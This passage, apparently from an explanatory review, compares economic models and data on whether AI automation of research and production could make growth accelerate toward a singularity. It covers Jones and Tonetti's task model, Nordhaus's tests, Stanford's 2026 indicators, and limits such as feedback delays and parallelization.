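Tadepalli models automation within AI research and asks whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. For that to happen, AI progress has to improve both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work the same chips can do on those tasks. The table shows why, with σ at 0.5 and research output as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

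| Share of tasks AI can do | AI does the work of 4 times the staff | AI does the work of 400 times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 24 |
| 99% | 5 | 392 |

In the left column, making AI capable of more tasks does not raise output, because AI labour is already too scarce to cover them. In the top row, a hundredfold gain in efficiency raises output less than fivefold, because the 20 percent of tasks that people still do limit output. Output is very high only when AI is both broadly capable and efficient.

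An explosion therefore requires two ratios to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

capability returns = [x/(1 − σ)] / growth of research input

Here x is the rate at which research tasks are automated. People supplied most of the past research input, and AI laboratories increased their staff about 2.4-fold a year. If that staff growth made AI's potential contribution to research grow at least as fast, AI could replace the new recruits and sustain the loop by itself.

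Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast AI efficiency is rising, measured by the fall in computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. The combined estimate is a 2.5-fold rise a year, which puts the efficiency returns at 1.07, only just above the threshold.

To measure capability, Tadepalli uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on tasks and measures each task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The task length at which AI systems succeed half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the range of lengths among METR's tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do. Slightly less than half of the progress came from better software and the rest from more computing power, so software alone would let AI take over about 69 percent of the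 remaining research work each year. With σ at 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45.

That pace looks too fast. Including the gains from more computing power, people's share of research work would have fallen by 92 percent a year, to less than 1 percent of its original level after two years. Yet Cunningham and colleagues report that in early 2025 there was still no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. The gap may arise partly because the calculation applies only to tasks above a minimum length. Another likely reason is that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas real research also involves deciding what to work on and coordinating with colleagues, which can be hard for AI however long they take.

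To allow for uncertainty in the inputs, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns exceed 1, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only the capability returns exceed 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency returns exceed 1 | 7% |
| Neither exceeds 1 | 7% |

The 49 percent figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so Tadepalli cautions against reading it as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations. Progress kept accelerating in 85 percent of the simulations in the top fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the bottom fifth. Existing estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year.

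The capability result depends on the assumption that people's share of the work shrinks toward zero. If people always had to do 5 percent of research tasks, the capability condition would eventually fail in every simulation, however fast early progress was. In this model, AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as an efficiency gain, so it couldn't make up for the tasks it couldn't do.

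The fixed number of chips makes the efficiency condition stricter than it would be in a growing economy. If AI's earnings paid for more chips, or AI designed better ones, the number of AI workers could grow even if software efficiency improved slowly. AI would still have to learn the remaining research tasks quickly enough to put those workers to use.

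## What sectoral productivity data show

Productivity has grown far faster in some American sectors than in others. Total factor productivity (TFP) in computers and electronics grew by 12.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2017, according to the official figures that Jones and Tonetti use, compared with 1.7 percent in both car making and retail. Over those thirty years, productivity was multiplied by 47 in computers and by 1.7 in the other two. Computing power became 100 million times cheaper in the half century after 1970, according to Conversable Economist. Meanwhile, the American economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

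### How much the slow sectors have cost

Measured productivity in several large services has grown slowly or fallen since the 1940s. In slides from 2017, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi report that productivity in education grew by 0.5 or 1.1 percent a year, depending on the measure. It fell slightly in health and social work, and by about 1 percent a year in hotels and restaurants. Some of these declines may be measurement errors. If hospitals cure more patients than they used to and this is not counted in the statistics, health care looks more stagnant than it is.

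In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), the economist William Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions on American industries from 1948 to 2001. He found that prices rose and real output fell in stagnant industries relative to the rest of the economy. The growing share of these industries also lowered overall productivity growth.

According to the slides, productivity would have grown by 2.44 percent a year with America's 1947 mix of industries, but by only 1.72 percent with its 2010 mix. The shift toward industries with slow productivity growth had therefore reduced annual growth by about 0.7 percentage points by the end of the period. Sorting services into one fast group and one slow group gives almost the same result as using all 30 industries, so Baumol's simple model fits the American record quite well.

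The drag built up gradually, so its average over the whole period was smaller. Baqaee and Farhi's figures for 1948 to 2014 work out to about 0.16 percentage points a year. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, studied 89 categories of consumer goods and services and found a drag of about 0.1 percentage points a year since 1929. Six of the categories, including internet services and telephones, went against the pattern as a group, with steadily falling prices and a rising share of spending.

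Economists disagree about how much this drag has contributed to the slowdown in productivity growth since the war. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2024), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, consider it an important cause. Şen (2020), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector, Baumol's Cost Disease*, attributes only a small share of the slowdown to it and expects it to weaken further in rich countries, because some services improve quickly and people can substitute them for other things. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) also expect the drag to fade quickly in the United States, but not in Europe, where stagnant services are expanding more. If services with fast productivity growth can replace slower ones, total growth need not fall to the rate of the slowest sector.

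Uneven progress may also slow growth by making innovation harder. A company trying to build a better electric car, for example, may gain little from better software if motors and batteries don't improve too. In *Bottlenecks* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson find that an American industry's productivity grows more slowly when progress is more uneven among its suppliers. They estimate that productivity in American manufacturing, the only sector the estimate covers, would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if this unevenness had stayed at its level of 1977 to 1987.

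### Separating machines from people

None of these figures shows how much growth came from automation. Jones and Tonetti try to measure this with their model of complementary tasks, in which people and machines improve at different rates. In that model,

TFP growth = baseline + s_K · (machines' lead)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus progress from other sources, such as better products. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, in percentage points a year. The lead is weighted by s_K, capital's share of income.

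The data for private business as a whole come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the data for farming from the Department of Agriculture, and the data for the other industries from a joint dataset of two federal agencies. They include output, inputs and income shares, but not the baseline or the machines' lead. Jones and Tonetti calculate these two in three steps, which are easiest to follow using the numbers for private business.

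1. Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, shows how fast labour became more effective. The answer is 2.3 percent a year.
2. Part of that gain came from automation, which concentrated people on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3 and an automation rate x of 1.7 percent, automation contributed at least x/(1 − σ), or 2.4 points. That leaves a baseline of at most −0.1 percent.
3. TFP grew by 1.2 percent, so the machines' lead must account for the other 1.3 points. Since capital's share averaged 35 percent, the lead was at least 1.3/0.35, or about 3.7 points a year. Jones and Tonetti get 3.6 from unrounded figures.

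A baseline near zero means that people have hardly improved at the tasks they still do, apart from the effect of more schooling, which the official figures already take out. Jones and Tonetti suspect that a graduate today would not be much better than one from 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer.

The words "at least" depend on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks that people keep. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Long calculations took clerks many hours but were simple for early computers, whereas walking across a cluttered room is easy for people and hard for machines. If machines had instead started with tasks that needed little labour, the lead could be smaller than the calculation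 implies.

### Asking a language model what machines could do

No official series records how many tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search the historical literature. For each sector, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed at the start of the period. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task, decade by decade. The average over all tasks is the share automated, and the change in that share is the automation rate.

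By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950. Taking over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year would have brought their share to about 80 percent by 2023. Among individual industries, the recent share is highest in computers and electronics, at more than 85 percent, and lowest in retail, at about half.

| Sector | Period | TFP growth a year | Automation rate a year | Machines' lead, in points a year (at least) |
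|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 |
| Farming | 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 |
| Retail | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 |
| Software | 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 |

In every sector, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. But fast automation did not always bring fast productivity growth. Software automated twice as quickly as retail, yet its productivity grew at almost the same rate. In computers, the baseline could account for as much as 9.0 of the 12.8 points of productivity growth, so much of that sector's progress may have come from better chips and other products rather than from machines doing more of the factory work.

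Jones and Tonetti call the automation shares a "heroic measurement". The tool was instructed to avoid theoretical papers on growth, which reduces the risk that it would repeat what economists already believe. But nobody can check its estimate for a year such as 1967 against a count made at the time. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. In an earlier abstract, they put the gap at 5 points or more, although that compared machines with people and other progress combined.

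### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti ask how much slower growth would have been if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950. They keep the rates at which machines and people improve the same. In this experiment, a tractor can get better at ploughing every year, but nobody can build a combine harvester for work that people were still doing by hand.

Because tasks are complements, spending on machine-made tasks shrinks as they get cheaper, which lowers capital's share of income. New automation offset this, and capital's share stood at 42 percent in 2023. Without new automation, the share would have fallen to practically zero, and further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing to total output. TFP growth, which averaged 1.2 percent a year, would have been 1.0 percentage points lower, a loss of 87 percent in unrounded figures.

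| Sector | Automation frozen in | TFP growth lost (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 87% |
| Farming | 1950 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 57% |
| Retail | 1987 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 50% |

The loss is largest for private business mainly because the freeze lasts 73 years there, compared with 30 in most other sectors. Farming loses less because it relies more on capital. Its capital share would still be about 13 percent after falling for 71 years.

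The experiment is an accounting exercise that leaves out how inventors would have responded to the freeze. If machines could never take over new tasks, firms would have had less reason to improve them and more reason to help people work better, so the true loss might have been larger or smaller than 87 percent.

The figure also depends on what counts as automation. On the narrowest definition, which counts only the moment of switching from people to machines, automation contributes nothing, because the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. New firms contribute very little if Apple counts as new only in its first year, but nearly everything if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new. In a summary of a talk in February 2026, Jones and Tonetti put automation's share of past growth at around half.

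The next table shows how the results change with σ and with the automation rate.

| Result | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead in private business (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Machines' lead in software (at least) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.3 | −1.0 |
| TFP growth lost in private business (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not reported |

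A loss of 134 percent means that productivity would have fallen. The main conclusion holds throughout this range of σ, since even the lowest figure attributes more than half of TFP growth to the spread of automation. It no longer holds if the automation rate is halved. Machines could then have improved as little as 0.1 points a year faster than people in private business, and in software they might have improved more slowly than people. The data would still be consistent with a lead of several points but would no longer prove it. The result therefore depends more on the automation rate, which is based on ChatGPT's reading of economic history, than on σ.

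If the estimates are roughly right, they explain why half a century of rapid progress in computing left total growth unchanged. Better machines raise growth for long only if they keep taking over more tasks. In private business, they took over close to 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, slightly less since 2000, and a constant automation rate produces constant growth.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

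Other economists have looked for early signs of acceleration in the national accounts. Nordhaus's paper on the singularity, published in final form in 2021, proposes six tests. They come from a model with two inputs, labour and "information capital" such as computers and software, in which growth accelerates if the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is above 1.

In Nordhaus's simulation, σ is 1.25 and information capital improves by 10 percent a year. Growth stays moderate for decades, then rises very steeply after about 70 years. Wages also rise steeply, because output grows enough to outweigh the fall in labor's share of income to almost zero. Growth passes 20 percent a year, Nordhaus's marker for the start of the singularity, at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent.

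Nordhaus applied the tests to American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which studies the economic effects of AI, has since updated three of them. The last column gives its ratings for July 2026, from *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026).

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Dropped: hard to measure regularly |
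| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, reaching 80% around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped: could go either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but more than a century away | Mild on two measures, strong on one |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No | Dropped for now: hard to measure |

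The last test addresses an argument made by some people in Silicon Valley, that productivity was already soaring and statisticians had failed to notice. If they were right, firms that use computers would have been getting much better equipment than the figures showed, and their own productivity would have seemed to rise for no reason. Nordhaus looked for such a rise outside the computer industry and found none across the board.

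Nordhaus gets the date of 2100 by extending a linear trend. Capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that pace it would take about 85 years to go from 40 to 80 percent. He allows for an error of 20 years either way. Some of the rise may come from housing or from errors in measuring income.

These tests would miss some of the ways growth accelerates in other models. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, growth accelerates for 150 years while capital's share stays constant, so a constant share would not rule out acceleration. A rising share would not confirm it either, because automation can raise capital's share without raising growth if machines improve slowly.

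The Stanford group dropped the capital-to-output ratio as a test for a similar reason. Firms might first build many data centres that produce little, which would raise the ratio. If machines then became far more productive, each unit of capital would yield more output and the ratio would fall.

### How the indicators stood in 2026

The Stanford group added seven indicators of its own, for a total of twelve. In July 2026, it rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. The six neutral indicators included the growth rates of output, labour productivity and TFP.

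The group estimates where each indicator's trend stood in 2010 and simulates how far it might have drifted from that level by chance. It rates an indicator "strong" if the latest value is higher than 95 percent of the simulations. An indicator that has kept rising since 2010 can therefore be rated strong without any recent change. The two indicators rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were continuing trends that began long before modern AI.

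Computing equipment shows a similar pattern. Its share of all business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since recovered only to its early-2000s level, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

Two of the new indicators help assess whether machines can build machines. They measure the share of each dollar spent on a product that eventually goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. At 100 percent, machines would be reproducing themselves without human labour. In electronics, where one might expect the first signs, the share was flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry was also flat, and below its peak from earlier in the century.

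The signal from real interest rates moved from neutral in June to mild in July. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so expectations of explosive growth should push rates up. Government borrowing can also raise them, so the signal is weak by itself. Electricity generation was growing a little faster than usual, but total energy use was not.

Philip Trammell, who works on the project, said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's June edition that the macroeconomic data still showed little sign of rapid automation. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, had been more optimistic in February, when Fortune (2026) reported his view that a productivity revival was under way. In the same article, Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology had risen in the third quarter while employment there fell, and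 concluded that AI was already contributing a lot to productivity.

The two views are compatible. Baumol's model would lead one to expect a surge in one fast sector, and such a surge barely moves the total while that sector is small. The Stanford group also chose direct measures of economic effects over early signs, so the indicators would show an acceleration only after it had begun. Neutral ratings in mid-2026 are therefore weak evidence about the 2030s.

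### Has past automation ever made growth accelerate?

Automation has not produced a lasting acceleration in growth in the richest economies since the late nineteenth century. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person there has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years.

Productivity growth was less steady. Nordhaus finds that American TFP growth, measured by decade from 1890, rose until the 1950s and then declined, to about 1.0 percent a year in 2000 to 2014. An economist who extrapolated the trend in 1955 would have wrongly predicted that growth would keep rising. This pattern resembles the ten-sector economy whose last sector resists automation, where growth rises for decades and then falls. The resemblance is only suggestive, since no one has shown that automation caused both the rise and the fall.

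Growth of 3 percent a year multiplies output about 7 trillion-fold in a thousand years. If the world economy had always grown that fast, its annual output a thousand years ago would have been worth less than $20 in today's money. Growth must therefore have been far slower for most of history, and at some point it sped up greatly.

Davidson explains both the long acceleration and the recent stability of growth with one feedback loop. For most of the past 10,000 years, more output meant more food, which allowed more people to survive. More people had more ideas and produced more output. Labour, capital and technology all grew in response to output, which can make growth super-exponential. As countries became rich, families began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more people. This broke the loop and left growth steady. AI that could do people's work would restore the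 loop, because an economy can use its output to build more machines.

Researchers dispute how smooth the long acceleration was. David Roodman fitted a single equation to the history of world output and found that the fitted trend leads to an explosion in output this century. In 2000, Robin Hanson had described the same history as a few long periods of exponential growth with abrupt jumps between them. A smooth curve implies that acceleration is normal and should resume, whereas a few jumps imply only that another is possible, and two or three past cases are a poor basis for guessing when. The data can hardly settle the dispute, because figures for the world economy before about 1500 are mostly educated guesses.

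In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, participants compared Roodman's projection with Nordhaus's tests. One argued that periods of fast and slow acceleration tend to persist, so the past 40 years of relative stagnation should push Roodman's date back by at least 20 to 40 years. The participant also thought population growth might have driven the whole acceleration, in which case it would not simply resume. But Nordhaus's tests seemed no more trustworthy to this participant, because they rely on a few decades of data and on strong assumptions about how technology affects the economy.

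The timing of the long acceleration matters more to the question of automation than its exact shape. Much of it came before powered machines, when people and animals did nearly all the work. It is therefore evidence that growth can accelerate when higher output leads to more workers and ideas, which raise output further, but much weaker evidence that automation will create such a feedback, because people still had to do the remaining tasks during the 150 years when machines took over most of them in rich economies.

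## Why calibrated models disagree about timing

In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, American growth rises slowly to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, while Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Both models contain the same feedback loop between ideas and automation, so the difference must come from the numbers the economists put in and from how better machines speed up research.

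### Ideas, automation and three long-run cases

Jones and Tonetti turn their accounting model into a forecast by adding a stock of ideas, Q, which grows according to

dQ/dt = q · R^λ · Q^φ

Here R is research spending, a constant share of output, and q sets the general speed. They set λ at 1 and φ at −2, following Bloom and colleagues' work on how much harder ideas have become to find. With these values, a permanent 1 percent rise in research spending eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of a percent, so r, the returns to research, is one third.

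Research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, so whatever automates the production of goods automates research too. New ideas improve machines a lot and people a little. Better machines and rising wages in turn speed up automation.

Jones and Tonetti use historical data to set how much new ideas improve machines. In the private-business run, 1 percent more ideas makes machines 4.13 percent more productive and people 0.5 percent more productive. These values reproduce the gap of 3.6 percentage points a year between the productivity growth of machines and people in American private business since 1950. In the computer run, 1 percent more ideas makes machines 9.96 percent more productive, so machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Jones and Tonetti regard the two runs as extremes and expect the truth to be a mix.

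Past data cannot show whether machines will ever take over the last tasks, so each run has three versions. The table gives the long-run results for private business.

| What happens to the last tasks | Capital's share of income | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| People always do 3 percent of tasks | Falls to zero | Falls to about 0.5% a year |
| Machines do every task by some date | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
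| People's share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it | Settles near 36% | Rises toward 19% a year |

### How strong the feedback is

In the version where people's share of tasks only shrinks toward zero, the outcome depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ:

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) · (θ_people + θ_machines · s/(1 − s))

Each of the two θs is the percentage gain in productivity from 1 percent more ideas, and s is capital's share of income. Φ is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1 percent.

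For private business, a 1 percent rise in research spending produces a third of a percent more ideas. Each 1 percent increase in ideas raises output by 0.5 percent through people and about 2.35 percent through machines, including the extra machines that people build with the higher output. The total is about 2.85 percent, so a 1 percent rise in research spending raises output by about a third of that, or 0.95 percent. For computers, the same calculation gives 2.06 percent.

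The threshold for Φ is 1, as it is for the sum of returns in Davidson and colleagues' condition. When Φ is below 1, growth in output per person settles at Φ·n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If Φ is 0.95 and the population grows by 1 percent a year, the formula gives growth of 19 percent a year, though the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate.

The private-business value is so close to 1 that I would not put much weight on which side it falls.

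 If capital's share settled at 38 percent instead of 36, Φ would pass 1, and capital's share was already 42 percent in 2023.

### The dates in each run

Both runs start in 2020. In all three versions of the private-business run, growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. Jones and Tonetti write that incomes would be 13 percent higher in 2060 than under constant growth. But if growth rose gradually to 2.5 percent in 2075, incomes would not be 13 percent higher until around 2075, so one of the dates looks wrong.

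Some of even this small acceleration may not come from faster automation. Jones and Tonetti's automation rate fits past growth only if other sources of productivity declined by 0.6 percent a year. In their simulation, this decline then fades slowly to zero. Once it has ended, growth is at least 0.6 percentage points higher even if automation never speeds up, and that gain is larger than the whole rise in growth by 2075.

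In the simulation, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, when people are about 2.4 times as rich as they would be with steady 2 percent growth. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some of the tasks. Under the hyperbolic equation, with e equal to Φ − 1, income would become infinite only 23 years after the start. Jones and Tonetti call that a rough approximation and attribute the slower explosion in the full model to weak links.

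In the run, the American economy is already growing at twice its usual rate in 2020, but the actual economy has not followed this path since then. If machines everywhere began to improve like computers at the end of 2026, the run's dates would be six or seven years later.

In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.5 and the machines' lead at 5 points a year. Φ was 1.40, so growth in the model exploded even if automation only continued its historical pattern. The March version lowered σ to 0.3, and Φ for private business fell below 1.

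That reversal hardly changed the forecast for the next few decades. In the January version, output is 4 percent above its old trend in 2040 and 19 percent above it in 2060. The gains are this small because an explosion that starts from 1.4 percent growth with Φ at 1.40 takes about 178 years. Changing whether a model predicts an explosion can therefore leave its forecast for the lifetimes of people now alive much the same.

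In the January paper, adding a single 25 percent jump in research productivity to the automation already in the model raised output in 2040 to 22 percent above trend, instead of 4 percent. In slides from May, Jones shows faster growth in the computer run, reaching 13 percent by 2040, while the private-business run barely changes. A still later version, quoted in a July blog post, uses a σ of 0.2.

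### Where the gap comes from

The table compares the March runs with the six-year simulation. The simulation's feedback figure comes from the simplified condition, in which the returns from each use of AI workers add up to 1.32.

| Assumption | Private-business run | Computer run | Six-year simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ between tasks | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Automation | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year at first | About 4% a year at first | All software research and 5% of other tasks, at once |
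| Initial pace of improvement | Machines: about 4% a year | Machines: about 10% a year | AI: recent trends |
| Returns to research | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 for software, 5 for chips, 0.32 elsewhere |
| Feedback (threshold is 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 | 1.32 |
| Singularity | None, unless machines do every task | Around 2060 | Within six years |

The effect of σ is easiest to see in a second formula for Φ, which Jones and Tonetti use to connect it to the data:

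Φ ≈ (people's improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

The numerator is the growth that new ideas generate, through people and through automation at rate x. The denominator is the growth of output, and therefore of the research spending that produces those ideas. If people improve by 0.5 percent a year and output grows by 3 percent, the formula gives these values.

| σ | Φ with x at 1.7% | Φ with x at 4% |
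|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7 strengthens the feedback about as much as switching from private business to computers. But a high σ is hard to reconcile with the historical data. At 0.7, automation at 1.7 percent a year would have added 5.7 points to annual growth, and other factors would have had to subtract almost 4 points. At σ = 1, capital's share of income would roughly equal the machines' share of tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 81 percent in 2023. That is almost twice capital's actual share. So either σ is well below 1 for the economy as a whole, or ChatGPT's estimates of past automation are far too high.

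Davidson and colleagues' result does not require σ to be 1 if automation keeps pace with the growing number of AI workers. The models differ in how automation happens. If people's share of tasks fell at a constant 4 percent a year, it would take 58 years to fall by nine tenths. In the six-year simulation, AI does all software research from the first day, so the six years begin only when AI can do that work. If that happened in 2045, the singularity would arrive by 2051, not long before the one in the computer run.

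The feedback loops also differ greatly in speed. The computer run is further past its threshold than the six-year simulation, but it takes decades longer because its economy starts out growing at only 4.2 percent a year. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms triples every year. Jones and Tonetti average over all machines, including tractors and delivery vans.

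The gap in the returns to research is smaller than it looks, because the one-third figure measures the return in ideas, and each idea improves machines by much more than 1 percent. Measured by machine productivity, the returns are 1.4 in the private-business run and 3.3 in the computer run, compared with Davidson and colleagues' values of 1 for software and 5 for chips.

The route by which automation speeds up research matters more. In Jones and Tonetti's model, better machines speed up research only by raising the output of the whole economy, of which research gets a fixed share. A shortage of nurses or electricians therefore holds back research spending as well. In Davidson and colleagues' model, better software immediately adds AI researchers, even if the rest of the economy lags behind.

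### A model with costs of expanding quickly

The research group Epoch AI built a third model, *GATE* (2025), which falls between these two in structure. Like Davidson and colleagues' model, it separates hardware research from software research. Progress in either makes computing power more effective, and the economy divides that power between training AI and running it. Automation depends on how capable AI has become, so the modelers don't have to assume it at the start.

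*GATE* also makes it costly to expand quickly. An industry that tries to double its chip factories in one year pays more per factory than one that takes five years, so investors spread the expansion out even when they expect large returns. These adjustment costs apply to computing equipment and all other capital. Jones and Tonetti's model has no adjustment costs, but it fixes investment at 20 percent of output, which also prevents a sudden building boom.

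Users can change *GATE*'s main assumptions about technology, preferences and frictions, so it is more a way to find out which assumptions a predicted date depends on than a rival forecast. Jones and Tonetti list it among the models in which explosive growth is possible.

### Criticisms of the slow timetable

Coey doubts that Jones and Tonetti's paper will change the minds of AI optimists, since a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognized all its parts. Coey objects that the model leaves out research aimed at bottlenecks and has only one kind of idea. In the model, a better algorithm and a better tractor add to the same stock of ideas, so AI that improves AI cannot form its own feedback loop. Davidson and colleagues' model, which has separate technologies, is one answer to the second objection.

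Another objection is that AI may change the parameters themselves. It could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and help them choose better experiments, which would raise λ. Raising φ could matter a great deal, since a change from −2 to −1 would increase Φ for private business from 0.95 to about 1.4. λ has less room to rise because Jones and Tonetti already set it at 1, its value when no research is duplicated.

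Coey also suggests adding digital workers, which the economy could build up through investment in AI. By itself this would change little, since the economy in the model can already accumulate machines that can replace people. It would matter if digital workers were good at the tasks where other machines are worst.

Finally, in the model either a person or a machine does each task, but many people now use AI to do their own jobs better. If that made people improve by 1.5 percent a year instead of 0.5, Φ for private business would be about 1.3. The historical estimates show that people have improved almost not at all in this way since 1950, so AI would have to help them in a way that computers apparently did not.

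Coey concedes that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. The 11 March post discusses the January numbers. The version of 29 March added the computer run, which partly answers the complaint that the forecast only extrapolated from the past.

Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest run. The blogger attributes nearly all of this disagreement to the timing of robots, expecting general-purpose robots to match a typical worker around 2030, while the slow run implies that this happens in the 2040s or later. Once people are no longer the weak links, σ between human tasks no longer matters.

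The argument depends on the claim that the trend broke when AI systems began to transfer what they learn from one task to another, about a decade ago. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. People might keep doing some work, such as caring for dementia patients, but the blogger doubts that growth depends on it.

Bayesian Investor does not run the model with these assumptions. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. For that to fall to 1 percent by 2030, machines would have to take over the remaining tasks at a rate of about 42 percent a year, about 25 times the historical rate. If they did, the model would produce very fast growth, so the dispute is about how quickly robots will take over tasks and has little to do with economics.

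Jones expects a slower pace, mostly on historical grounds. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the American military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Jones also notes that in research, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist adds that organizations and politics may adapt slowly even when the technology is ready. Jones still expects AI to have far larger effects between 2015 and 2045 than the internet had between 1990 and 2020.

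### The time it takes to go round the loop

In both Jones and Tonetti's model and Davidson and colleagues' model, feedback is continuous, so each improvement immediately starts to help with the next. Ord compares the real process to audio feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel from the speaker to the microphone, and the volume rises in steps. People hear a smooth howl because the steps are so short. In AI development, a step could last months or years.

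Ord calls the length of a step the generation time. Solomonoff's digital researchers reach infinite speed after four years only because their generation time shrinks toward zero. If no doubling could take less than three months, their speed would be 32 times its starting level after four years and 512 times after five. Most people would still call this an explosion, even though the speed never becomes infinite.

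Such delays matter most for forecasts of the earliest acceleration. If each round took two years because it included designing a chip and building a factory for it, only three rounds would fit into six years. A model run in which growth reaches 2.5 percent by 2075 would hardly change. Ord concludes that super-exponential growth that never reaches infinity is one of the main scenarios, although it is only a narrow possibility in continuous models.

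Ord also points to an omission that might lead the model to understate the speed of progress. Davidson and colleagues measure AI by its efficiency, so their loop produces more AI workers of the same ability, but AI could also use research to become more intelligent.

### How many researchers can work at once

Trammell (2026), Epoch AI's head of economics, considers a limit on parallel research within each round in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second team that writes the same paper adds nothing to knowledge. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

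The usual models allow for some duplication through λ, but still assume that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test improvements in sequence. Trammell therefore caps useful research effort at whichever is scarcer, researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at once, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

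What happens after full automation depends on how quickly that technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold.
- If it improves more slowly than their number but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

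The limit could determine whether growth explodes in the six-year simulation. Research provides about 1.27 of the 1.32 total in the simplified condition. If useful research effort grew only half as fast as the number of AI workers, the total would fall to about 0.69, and growth would not explode. Effort would have to grow about three quarters as fast as the number of AI workers for the total to reach 1.

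We can learn little about this limit from past data if Trammell is right that researchers have usually been scarcer than ways to coordinate them. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their notes. That could bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and some experiments are long computations that only faster chips can shorten.

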